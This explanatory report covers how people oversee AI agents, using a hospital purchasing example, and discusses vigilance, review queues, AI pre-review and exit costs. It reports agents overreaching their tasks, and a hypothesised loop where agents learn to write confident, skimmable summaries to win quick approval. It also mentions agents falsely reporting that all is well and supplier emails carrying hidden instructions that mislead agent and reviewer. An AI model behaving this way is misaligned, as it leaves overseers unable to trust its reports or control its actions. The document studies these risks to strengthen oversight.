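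*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared how well people avoided manipulative website designs when working alone and when overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent. Participants completed eight tasks each way. They generally avoided the manipulation better as overseers, although their attention narrowed. Automation bias is therefore not inevitable. But this result may not carry over to months of supervision in which almost nothing goes wrong, because the study used a single session of sixteen tasks built around manipulative designs.

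### Rare problems and wandering attention

Long stretches without a problem also affect how well people check. In older experiments on *vigilance*, the ability to stay alert over time, people watched for brief signals and were more likely to miss rare ones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image, unlike these signals, stays in view until the radiologist moves on. So does a check-in report. The director can still miss a glove shortage by deciding too soon that the report contains nothing of interest, though not by glancing away for a second.

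Psychologists have tested this with *visual search*, in which people look for a target in a series of pictures. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reduced the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same pattern with baggage images, mammograms and driving hazards. Training does not remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and US airport screeners among the people affected.

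A baggage-screening game let researchers study much rarer targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

Early work explained the misses by saying that people become more ready to answer that no target is there when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies then found that searchers often never look directly at a rare target, and are more likely to dismiss it when they do. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested another explanation. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes. The T was present in 10% of displays for one group and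 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between rare and common targets. The result relies on people's own reports of their thoughts, but it implies that many misses come from a lapse of attention rather than a settled habit of answering that no target is there.

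People supervising agents caught a smaller share of the requests they should have blocked when such requests were rare. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and caught 13.6% of these commands. In the browser game, about 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and the 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. The three groups differed in their tasks, expertise and what they knew to look for, so rarity probably explains only part of the gap.

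Yan's experiment also suggests that fewer requests don't automatically get more attention. Another 35 people first chose a rule (always allow, ask or never allow) for each of four kinds of action. They then faced an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action individually. Most had chosen "ask" for nearly every rule, which put off the decision until the agent was waiting. Some of the overreach was also mild. For example, everyone in the rules group who was asked let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a person might reasonably welcome.

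Rarity also makes the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment harder to interpret. A tester who has seen fifty harmless prompts may be tired, but she has also learned that dangerous ones are very rare. A break would help with the tiredness but wouldn't change her expectation that the next prompt is harmless. This is one argument for seeded tests, in which someone places known-bad items among real requests.

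No study has measured whether reviewers of long mandates miss rare problems in the same way. The director does not read 1,420 reports in one sitting, so repetition should bore her less. But if the agent is off course at one renewal in ten, problems are as rare for her as the T was for Dewis and colleagues' low-frequency group. Each quarter without a problem also gives her more reason to expect none in the next.

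### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, beyond tiring people, "oversight degrades the overseer." Because agents act in many steps, a person who sees only the finished work will miss some errors, so she has to follow the process. In current products, this mostly means reading long streams of text and approving requests. Someone who does this for months gets less practice at the work itself and loses track of the situation, so she is poorly prepared to recognise a rare failure or take over when one occurs. In 1983, Bainbridge called this problem an "irony of automation" because the better the machine, the less practice its operator gets.

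Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could then reinforce itself. If developers use approvals as a training signal, a tired person's quick approval counts as a success. The agent can learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage even quicker approval. This resembles the deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' theory, except that here the evaluator's view worsens over time. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed agent.

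There is good evidence that attention can be poor within a session, as Anthropic's testers demonstrated, but much less evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers had become distant from the code they had to review. They also cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people were using AI to do their work, not supervising an agent. In *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents listed the erosion of their own understanding of the code among their main concerns, but this result doesn't measure whether their understanding had declined.

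Some evidence conflicts with this. Overseers avoided manipulative designs better than people working alone, and experienced Claude Code users interrupted more often than beginners. Neither finding is decisive, because the first comes from short tasks and the second can be interpreted in the two ways described above. Researchers could test this better by following the same supervisors for several months, planting errors in the agent's work, and comparing the share they catch with the share caught by colleagues who still do the job by hand.

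One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people may adapt to agents, as they learned to use search engines sensibly. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas someone must authorize an agent's actions as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is stronger for a coding session than for a quarterly renewal, where the director has time to think.

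Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools help but doubt that they will solve the problem, because an explanation is useful only to someone who is still thinking about it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. A new interface for reviewing an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could make reviewers less likely to ask for help.

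The last objection is that well-aligned agents will not need a vigilant overseer. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents. They add that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical, so training agents on those preferences could worsen the problem. Even if the hospital agent were perfectly obedient, someone would still need to notice that the group no longer wants the 10% cut.

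Fatigue and lost skill need different responses. The automated check beat people at catching dangerous commands, so the hospital group could use something similar for most single orders and save the director's attention for renewals. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. Practice matters most for the hospital group, because a rested director can still lack the knowledge to judge a report. By October, her buyers may not have negotiated a glove contract since January. If the agent reports that $6.40 a box is a good price, they can check the invoice but may no longer know whether a supplier would have accepted less.

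## One principal, many agents

Suppose the hospital group now runs thirty agents, each with a mandate for one kind of supply, such as linen or surgical implants, and the purchasing director reviews them all. The agents work day and night, and each needs renewal every 20 hours, as in the earlier example. That makes 30 × 24/20, or 36 renewals a day. At 15 minutes each, they would take her nine hours. She could decide 32 in an eight-hour day, so the backlog would grow by four a day.

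At 10 minutes each, the renewals take six hours, or three-quarters of her day. She can keep up, but agents will still have to wait, because some requests will arrive while she is handling others.

### How long a request waits

In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from request to decision is

W = s/(1 − ρ)

Here s is the average length of a review and ρ (rho) is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. If s is 10 minutes and ρ is 0.75, W is 40 minutes, of which 30 are waiting. The delay grows steeply as reviews take up more of the reviewer's time.

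| Agents | Renewals a day | Share of the day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 30 | 36 | 75% | 40 minutes |
| 36 | 43.2 | 90% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 38 | 45.6 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 40 | 48 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The model assumes that one person reviews requests in order of arrival, that requests arrive at random but at a steady average rate during her shift, and that many reviews are short while a few are very long. It also assumes that the queue has run long enough to reach a steady state.

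The 40-minute average is somewhat pessimistic. It would fall to 25 minutes if every review took exactly 10 minutes. But the model doesn't account for event triggers arriving in bunches. If one supplier's bankruptcy triggers reviews for ten agents at once, the tenth waits 90 minutes before the director opens its request.

The assumption about her shift matters most. If requests arrived evenly around the clock, 24 of the 36 would come while she was away, and she would need the first 5 hours and 20 minutes of each shift to clear the backlog. Giving each agent a fixed daily appointment would be simpler. Under the interval formula, a 24-hour interval is less than 2% worse than a 20-hour one, and only event-triggered requests would have to queue.

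### Fan-out, a measure from robotics

In robotics research, *fan-out* is the number of robots one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time, N, is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, I, is how long the operator needs to correct it.

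Fan-out = (N + I)/I

With a neglect time of 20 hours and an interaction time of 10 minutes, fan-out is 121. A director who works eight hours a day could handle a third of that, or about 40 agents. At that number, the queue also grows without limit.

In practice the number is lower. Olsen and Goodrich point out that each robot takes more effort as more are added, because the operator has more to remember. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in one simulated search task the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, though the figure probably depends heavily on the task.

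Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting, W:

Fan-out = N/(I + W) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another, or because she has not noticed that it needs help. In simulated missions with four drones, including these waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of failure to notice. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36%. If these percentages carried over, the director's 40 agents would drop to about 13 or 26.

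Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that load, the director could review 28 agents. If her other duties left her two hours a day for reviews, the limit would be seven.

Fan-out fits AI agents imperfectly. The simple robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example visibly stops when it hits a tree, but an agent that has gone off course may keep reporting that all is well, so its neglect time is hard to measure. The formula also treats the machines as identical and independent. The hospital group's agents have different mandates, so the director has to recall a different set of facts for each one, and they can affect one another, for example by all promising volume to the same manufacturer. Delay can also do more lasting harm than it would with a drone that can return to its course, because a late review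 does not cancel a signed contract.

### Supervising coding agents in parallel

Software developers already run several agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and found that they most commonly ran three sessions at a time. Each developer's usual maximum was between three and eight, though one described assigning small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

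Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, logs each agent's work and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two sets of six programming tasks for up to 20 minutes, one set with the tool and one without.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
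| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (out of 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The developers completed tasks 63% faster, but the last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. One participant described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. The developers did not have to review the code, so the study cannot show whether they would have caught more or fewer mistakes. A similar dashboard would probably help the director keep up with thirty agents, but it might not help her judge them.

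Judging even one agent's work is hard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with one coding agent to help. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. Although the participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

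They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the figures don't prove that slower reviews catch more. But they do suggest that a short queue can be misleading. With 36 reviews a day, a director who spent 5.8 minutes on each would give decisions in about 10 minutes on average, compared with 57 minutes for one who spent 10.8, and would look much better on a chart of response times.

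Participants also seemed to become more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the effect is real, catching one bad agent in the morning will do little to improve the director's reviews that afternoon.

### How much review a reliability target needs

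The director could save time by reviewing only the doubtful cases, provided something identifies them. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. A typical audit asked whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence, and a human would review any verdict below a confidence threshold. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

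R = ca + (1 − c)h

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts, and h is the chance that a reviewed case ends up correct. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet needed review of 29.6%, because Sonnet's confidence predicted its errors better. For a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of its cases.

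Confidence was only weakly related to whether a verdict was correct throughout. When one correct and one wrong verdict from the same system were compared, the correct one had the higher confidence between 56% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Chatrath and colleagues also assumed h to be 90% rather than measuring it. Sonnet's arrangement would still qualify with h as low as 68%, but GPT-5.4's would need at least 81%. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 39% of hidden defects. Their programming tasks differ from clinical audits, but the hospital group should still measure its own reviewers before relying on a figure like 90%.

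### Four ways to divide limited attention

Suppose the director oversees ten agents and has time for two thorough reviews a week. The two agents for implants and drugs would each cause $50,000 of harm a week if they went off course, and the other eight would each cause $3,000. A thorough review always finds the problem if the agent reviewed has one. The figures in the last column are based on each agent having one problem during the year, starting at a random time.

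| Method | Cost of a problem at a large agent | Cost of a problem at a small agent | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by stakes: review the two large agents every week | $25,000 | $78,000 | $674,000 |
| Random sampling: draw any two agents each week | $225,000 | $13,500 | $558,000 |
| Grouping: treat the eight small agents as one mandate | $37,500 | $20,250 | $237,000 |
| Capping: run only the two large agents and two small ones | $50,000 | $3,000 | $106,000 |

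A principal who ranks agents by stakes never reviews the small ones, so a problem at one of them continues for an average of 26 weeks, until the end of the year. The principal also misses harm that no single agent causes, such as the harm from eight small agents all moving to the same manufacturer.

Random sampling leaves a large agent unreviewed for more than four weeks on average after it goes off course. Its advantages are that no agent can predict when it will be reviewed and that the results give a fair estimate of how often agents go wrong.

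Group review is good at finding a shared drift towards one manufacturer, because the director sees the combined purchases. But one agent's false savings can go unnoticed in the total, so the table is based on the assumption that a group review finds a single agent's problem only one time in five. Mandates belong in one group only if the agents do similar work under similar limits.

Capping causes the fewest problems, but the group loses whatever the other six agents would have saved. Managers may also try to get around a cap by giving four agents the work of ten, which leaves the director with just as much to check.

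A mixture works better than either of the first two methods. If each week she reviews one large agent in rotation and one small agent at random, the total falls to $280,000. She could also add grouping by reviewing the small agents' combined purchases once a month.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person, who is only sometimes available. Each agent can search for the answer, ask the person, or get on with other work. The paper proves that no ranking based on each agent's own situation can always be the best, because which question the person should answer first depends on all the others that are waiting. Its proposed rule estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the rule's average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to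 ask.

The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it does not account for mistakes by tired reviewers. It also concerns questions that an agent may be able to answer for itself, but an agent cannot decide for itself whether to renew its authorization. As in the model, though, an agent with other work to do can gain by asking for renewal early, because it stays busy while it waits.

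### A first review by another AI

A second AI system could check every report against the records before the director sees it. Suppose it refers 30% of the 36 daily reports to her for a 15-minute review and marks the rest as clear, and she spends two minutes on each cleared report. Her daily total falls from six hours to about three and a half. But nobody can do a serious review in two minutes, so the AI would in effect decide most cases.

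Some evidence suggests that such a reviewer would find useful information. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers conclude that an independent judge reading this unused evidence could have caught most of the failures. However, an AI model did the analysis with every run already known to have failed. A reviewer of live work would not know the outcome, and the study gives no false-alarm rate.

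The benefit of having two reviewers depends on whether they miss different things. Suppose the AI catches 80 of 100 problems and the director, working alone, would catch 50. If her misses are unrelated to the AI's, she finds 10 of the remaining 20. If the remaining 20 are problems that neither could find in the report, she finds none. Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, which is close to the second case.

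Errors can be shared for several reasons:

- The agent and its reviewer may run on the same model, or on models with similar training, and so find the same weak argument convincing.
- Both may rely on the same faulty record.
- A supplier's email may contain hidden instructions that mislead both.
- The director may adopt the AI's mistake. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agree more often with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

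Using a different company's model partly addresses the first cause, and giving the reviewer direct access to the finance ledger partly addresses the second. To limit anchoring, the director can decide a random tenth of cases, about four a day, before she sees the AI's verdict. Comparing her decisions with the AI's would also show how often they disagree.

Warnings help only if people act on them. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code despite an explicit warning from a monitor.

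The safest division of labour is probably to let the AI do the daily checks and leave renewal to the director. The AI could suspend an agent or let it continue under a mandate she has already granted, but could not extend the mandate's end date or widen the agent's powers. She would renew each mandate once a month, and at an hour each, thirty renewals would take less than a fifth of her working time. She would still decide whether the group wants the savings, which risks it accepts and what to do about effects that involve several mandates.

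### When the queue is full

*Oversight saturation* occurs when agents produce more work than people can review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that it can go unnoticed because approvals may continue at the usual rate while reviews get shorter. The group should set a workload limit for each reviewer in advance, based on how long a careful review takes.

The limit should leave some of the day free for event triggers. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that when people supervise several machines remotely, the time they have to intervene is one of the strongest predictors of whether they take over successfully, and often matters more than experience. A limit of 70% of an eight-hour day would leave the director almost two and a half hours for event triggers.

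Agents also need to apply for renewal early enough. In the simple queue with 30 agents, 95% of requests receive a decision within two hours, so an agent should apply at least two working hours before its authority ends. With 38 agents, it would have to apply ten working hours ahead.

Adding a second reviewer can shorten waits even if the number of agents doubles. If two people shared one queue for sixty agents, each would be as busy as the director is with thirty, but the average time to a decision would fall from 40 minutes to 23 because a request could go to whoever was free first. However, that reviewer may never have seen the agent's work before.

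If the queue is still full, the group should not grant any new mandates. An agent whose end date passes without a decision goes into a safe hold. The director should list beforehand which agents can pause with the least harm, so that she can review the agent that orders IV fluids before the one that orders office paper. Automatic extensions would clear the queue at once, but they would also give agents more authority without review on days when nobody had time to check them.

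## When stopping has become too costly

The purchasing director may have time to read every report, see good evidence that an agent is doing badly, and still be unable in practice to refuse renewal. The *exit cost*, K, is what it would cost the principal to stop the agent now. It can grow even while the agent works faithfully, because much of what makes an agent useful also makes it hard to replace.

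### How ordinary work raises the exit cost

The good report in March put the exit cost at $18,000, because the agent could sign only small contracts, which a buyer could take over. Suppose the group had instead given the agent wide powers in January and never asked about exit cost. The agent signs longer contracts because they are cheaper. Two old suppliers lose the group's orders and close their local depots. The group's buyers have little left to do, so most move to other departments. The agent also replaces the reorder list with its own ordering rules, which work well but which no employee has learned. Each of these steps saves money and stays within the mandate.

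| Cost of stopping the agent | End of January | End of August |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for leaving contracts | $15,000 | $180,000 |
| Higher prices until buyers find other suppliers | $10,000 | $140,000 |
| Hiring and training buyers | $20,000 | $110,000 |
| Working out the agent's ordering rules | $5,000 | $70,000 |
| Total (K) | $50,000 | $500,000 |

### The decision rule

Let L be the expected loss from letting the agent continue. The director should stop the agent only if

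L > K

Suppose she learns that the wards keep sending back products the agent has chosen, and she expects to lose $200,000 if it continues. If she learns this in January, she stops the agent, which leaves the group $150,000 better off than renewing. If she learns it in August, stopping would cost $300,000 more than it saved, so she renews. Both decisions are right given her figures, but it was a mistake to let K rise tenfold between January and August without anyone deciding that it should.

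L must include the losses over the whole time the agent would stay, not just the next quarter. If the agent loses $200,000 every quarter and K is $500,000, a director who compares K with only one quarter's loss will renew each time, and after three renewals she will have lost $600,000.

K should include only costs that the group would avoid by continuing. Suppose the project ends in December, and $350,000 of the $500,000 will be due then whether or not she stops in August. Stopping in August then adds only $150,000, which is less than the $200,000 she expects to lose by December, so she should stop.

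### Money already spent

By the end of August the group may have spent $800,000 of its project budget. That money is gone whether the director stops or renews, so it belongs in neither L nor K. Counting it as a reason to continue is the *sunk-cost error*. A cancellation fee is a real exit cost because the group pays it only if the director stops.

Psychologists call it *escalation of commitment* when people persist with a failing course of action because they committed to it earlier. To an observer, this can look the same as a sensible response to high exit costs, which is one reason it is hard to judge investors who keep funding weak projects.

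The best-known experiment on escalation is Staw's, from 1976. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) describes how students played an executive who gave $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then read how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between them. Students whose first choice had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, while those whose choice had done well gave it 46.0%. The effect was weaker among students who had inherited the first decision from someone else.

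Staw's students did not have enough information to tell which division would earn more, so they could defend either choice. The experiment therefore found that people chose differently after bad news, without showing that their choices were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues also adapted Staw's materials to advertising and product design and tested 365 people in seven comparisons. On average, people gave the option they had originally chosen 54.1% of the money after bad results and 55.2% after good ones, so there was little sign of escalation.

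Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers used the research-spending case again with another 365 people in a 2021 study in *Economics and Business Review*. Participants put more money into the division that was doing well, whether or not they had made the first choice themselves. The study did not copy Staw's exactly. It left out a step in which the students responsible for the first choice had to justify it in writing, which might have strengthened their commitment.

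Other attempts have given mixed results. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. Jackson and colleagues (2018) cite a 2012 review of more than 160 studies that found strong evidence that people escalate more after spending more money or time. Published studies may overstate the effect, since positive results are easier to publish. Even so, the evidence that past spending matters looks stronger than the evidence for Staw's claim about personal responsibility.

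In a working organisation, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone else. But *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people who had not made the first choice, but happened to favour it, reinvested about as much as those who had made it. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) found, in eight experiments with 6,076 people, that people also change their choices in response to money that others have spent. A new purchasing director at the hospital group who likes the project could therefore make the same error as the old one.

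Training people to avoid the error is not a safe plan either. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a well-known study of techniques for reducing escalation failed to replicate in 2021. An easy precaution is to show L and K side by side on the renewal request and record past spending only in the accounts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

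### Whether language models escalate

The group might ask the agent itself, or another model, whether the project should continue. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 6,500 trials in which o4-mini, an OpenAI model, did versions of Staw's task. The model gave a division that had done badly only $4.65 million of the $20 million, or 23%, when it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million when it had inherited the choice. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never endorsed an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division.

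Two other set-ups gave very different results, but both are hard to interpret. In one, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when they decided as equals and in 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The average share of money going to one division is reported as 46.2% in one group, 99.2% in the other and 48.7% overall, but the groups are almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73%.

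In the other set-up, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for two decades. His stock options depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce and paying a child's college tuition. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues had no comparison group without these pressures. An executive with such stock options has a personal reason to keep funding the division, so the model may simply have played the part well.

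*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a later test, found little or no sunk-cost effect in the model gpt-oss-120B. It varied the persona, the subject and the wording of a sunk-cost problem, with 160 responses in each of twelve conditions. The effect was exactly zero in nine conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three.

So a model that decides alone seems less prone to this error than people are, though none of these tests involved an agent judging months of its own work. If the hospital group wants a model's opinion on renewal, it should probably ask one with no assigned role in the project and give it only the expected future costs and savings.

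### What it is worth to be able to leave

The group can calculate the value of a low exit cost before anything goes wrong. Suppose that in January it can buy surgical implants on a one-year contract or on a six-month contract with an option to extend. By July it will know whether the surgeons accept the implants. There is a 60% chance that they will, in which case buying the implants for the second half of the year saves the group $200,000. If they don't, the group loses $150,000 in that half on implants that nobody uses.

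With the one-year contract, the expected value of the second half is

0.6 × $200,000 − 0.4 × $150,000 = $60,000

With the six-month contract, the group extends only if the surgeons are happy:

0.6 × $200,000 + 0.4 × $0 = $120,000

The right to leave is therefore worth $60,000. The group should choose the shorter contract if it costs less than $60,000 extra in the first six months, and otherwise the longer one.

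Economists call this *option value*. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for choices such as whether to build on a piece of land, which nobody can undo. In general, let S be the value of staying in the second period and E the value of exiting, both of which depend on what the group learns in the meantime. Writing "avg" for the expected value, the option is worth

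avg(max(S, E)) − max(avg(S), avg(E))

The first term is the result of learning and then choosing, and the second is the result of choosing now. The difference is never negative. In the implant example, it is $120,000 − $60,000 = $60,000.

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment analyses a firm that can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the two models are formally equivalent. Waiting is valuable only if the firm learns something it can still act on. If the surgeons would not try the implants until the following year, the six-month contract would have no extra value.

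Leaving is usually possible but not free. If the one-year contract let the group leave in July for $50,000, the second half would be worth $100,000 on average. Each dollar of exit cost lowers that value by 40 cents, because the group has a 40% chance of having to pay it. Once the fee reaches $150,000, leaving is no cheaper than staying, so the group is locked in.

### Keeping the exit cost down

The hospital group can reduce each part of the August figure.

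| Cost of stopping | Remedy | K without it | K with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for leaving contracts | Contracts that end soon after each renewal date | $180,000 | $20,000 |
| Higher prices until buyers find other suppliers | A second supplier with a small share of the orders | $140,000 | $30,000 |
| Hiring and training buyers | Rehearsed stops, run by buyers who stay in practice | $110,000 | $20,000 |
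| Working out the agent's ordering rules | A handover file | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | $500,000 | $80,000 |

To keep K from creeping up again, the mandate can cap it, for example at $100,000. The ledger that tracks the agent's spending can also add up the exit fees and send the director any contract that would break the cap. No ledger records how much the staff have forgotten, so the finance department has to estimate that part of K at each renewal. The cap needs to be well below the losses that would make the director want to stop. A cap of $300,000 would not have helped her when the expected loss was $200,000.

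Contracts should run for about six weeks past the renewal date, so that a buyer has time to take over after a refusal. If they ended on the renewal date itself, a refusal could leave the hospitals without gloves the next morning.

Even an exit cost of $80,000 can be an obstacle if the project has no money left. The director would have to ask the executives for funds in order to stop, but could renew with a signature. The group can avoid this by setting aside $100,000 of the $1.2 million as a wind-down reserve that the agent cannot spend. The reserve ensures that the group can pay K, though it doesn't reduce it.

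The handover file should list open orders, contracts, contacts, coming deadlines and the agent's ordering rules, with the reason for each rule. The agent can keep the file up to date, but the file is then a self-report, so someone has to test it. In a rehearsed stop, two buyers could run one hospital's ordering from the file for two days while the agent does read-only work. If they need three days for a job that should take one according to the file, the estimate of K is too low. Rehearsals also give the buyers some of the regular practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Rehearsals can delay orders, so the group should start with office paper and leave IV fluids until the buyers have managed the rest.

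### The price of short commitments

The obvious objection is cost. Suppliers charge more for short contracts, and a manufacturer won't build a depot near the hospitals for a customer who may leave in six weeks. The group also pays for a second supplier and for buyers it rarely needs.

Let q be the chance that the agent is off course at a renewal, and p the detection probability. The remedies are then worth, at each renewal,

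qp × (min(K₁, L) − min(K₂, L))

where K₁ is the exit cost without them and K₂ the exit cost with them. The formula uses the smaller of K and L because a director who notices the problem will either pay to leave or bear the loss, whichever is cheaper.

Suppose the remedies cost $30,000 a quarter and, as before, the chance of trouble is 10% and the loss is $500,000. If the review always notices the trouble, the remedies are worth 0.1 × ($500,000 − $80,000), or $42,000, and the group should pay for them. If the loss would be only $200,000, they are worth $12,000, and the group should not. If the loss is $500,000 but the review catches only one problem in five, they are worth $8,400, which is also less than they cost, and the group would do better to improve its reviews first.

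The group can often keep a useful investment without locking itself in. If a supplier needs to spend $60,000 on a depot, a two-year contract could carry an exit fee that starts at $60,000 and falls by $2,500 a month. The supplier recovers its money whether or not the group leaves early, and the group knows what leaving would cost in any month.

A long contract is also less of an obstacle to stopping the agent if any competent buyer can run it. If the director wants to replace the agent but is happy with the implants, a two-year implant contract makes stopping almost no harder. A one-month contract is a bigger obstacle if the orders depend on software that only the agent understands. The group can therefore accept some long commitments to suppliers, provided its own staff can manage them without the agent.

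## What staged projects and venture finance show

Companies that develop new products and investors who back start-ups release money in stages so they can stop a weak project before most of its budget is spent. The hospital group can copy this, but in both fields some reviews have stopped nothing, and some good projects have failed because they didn't get the next payment.

### Stages and gates

The stage-gate method, which Robert Cooper developed for new products, divides a project into stages, usually four to six, with a *gate* before each one. During a stage, the team carries out set tasks and gathers the information needed for the next investment decision. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the product developers' association PDMA, lists market assessments, product tests and production trials among these tasks. At the next gate, senior managers decide whether to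 pay for another stage. According to *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, about 75% of US product developers use some form of the method. Companies also use versions of it for projects that adopt and deploy AI.

KTN, a British innovation network, separates the evidence due at a gate into *deliverables*, which the team must bring, and *criteria*, which the deliverables must meet. If the deliverable is a forecast of market growth, the criterion might be growth of at least 6% a year. The managers can let the project through, send it back for more work or kill it. In a five-stage version from the Product Development Institute, the most senior people meet only for the last three gates.

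### Gates that stop nothing

Stage-Gate, the company that promotes the method, describes the ideal as a funnel, with fewer projects coming out than going in. *Gates Types and Their Components*, a handbook chapter, reports that the number of projects falls significantly from stage to stage, and marginally faster for radical innovations. This is weak evidence that gates work, because projects also end when teams give up on them between gates or companies cut budgets. The same chapter calls gate decisions the weakest part of the process.

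According to McKinsey's *Make milestones matter with ‘decision gates’*, gate meetings at most organisations review how mature the product is and spend little time on whether to continue, so people come to see them as formalities. McKinsey is a consultancy offering a remedy, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. Cooper has more reason to defend the method, but he also wants "gates with teeth" that weed out weak projects before the next stage's spending. He would add tracking between gates to spot trouble early, and regular reviews that rank all of a company's projects against one another.

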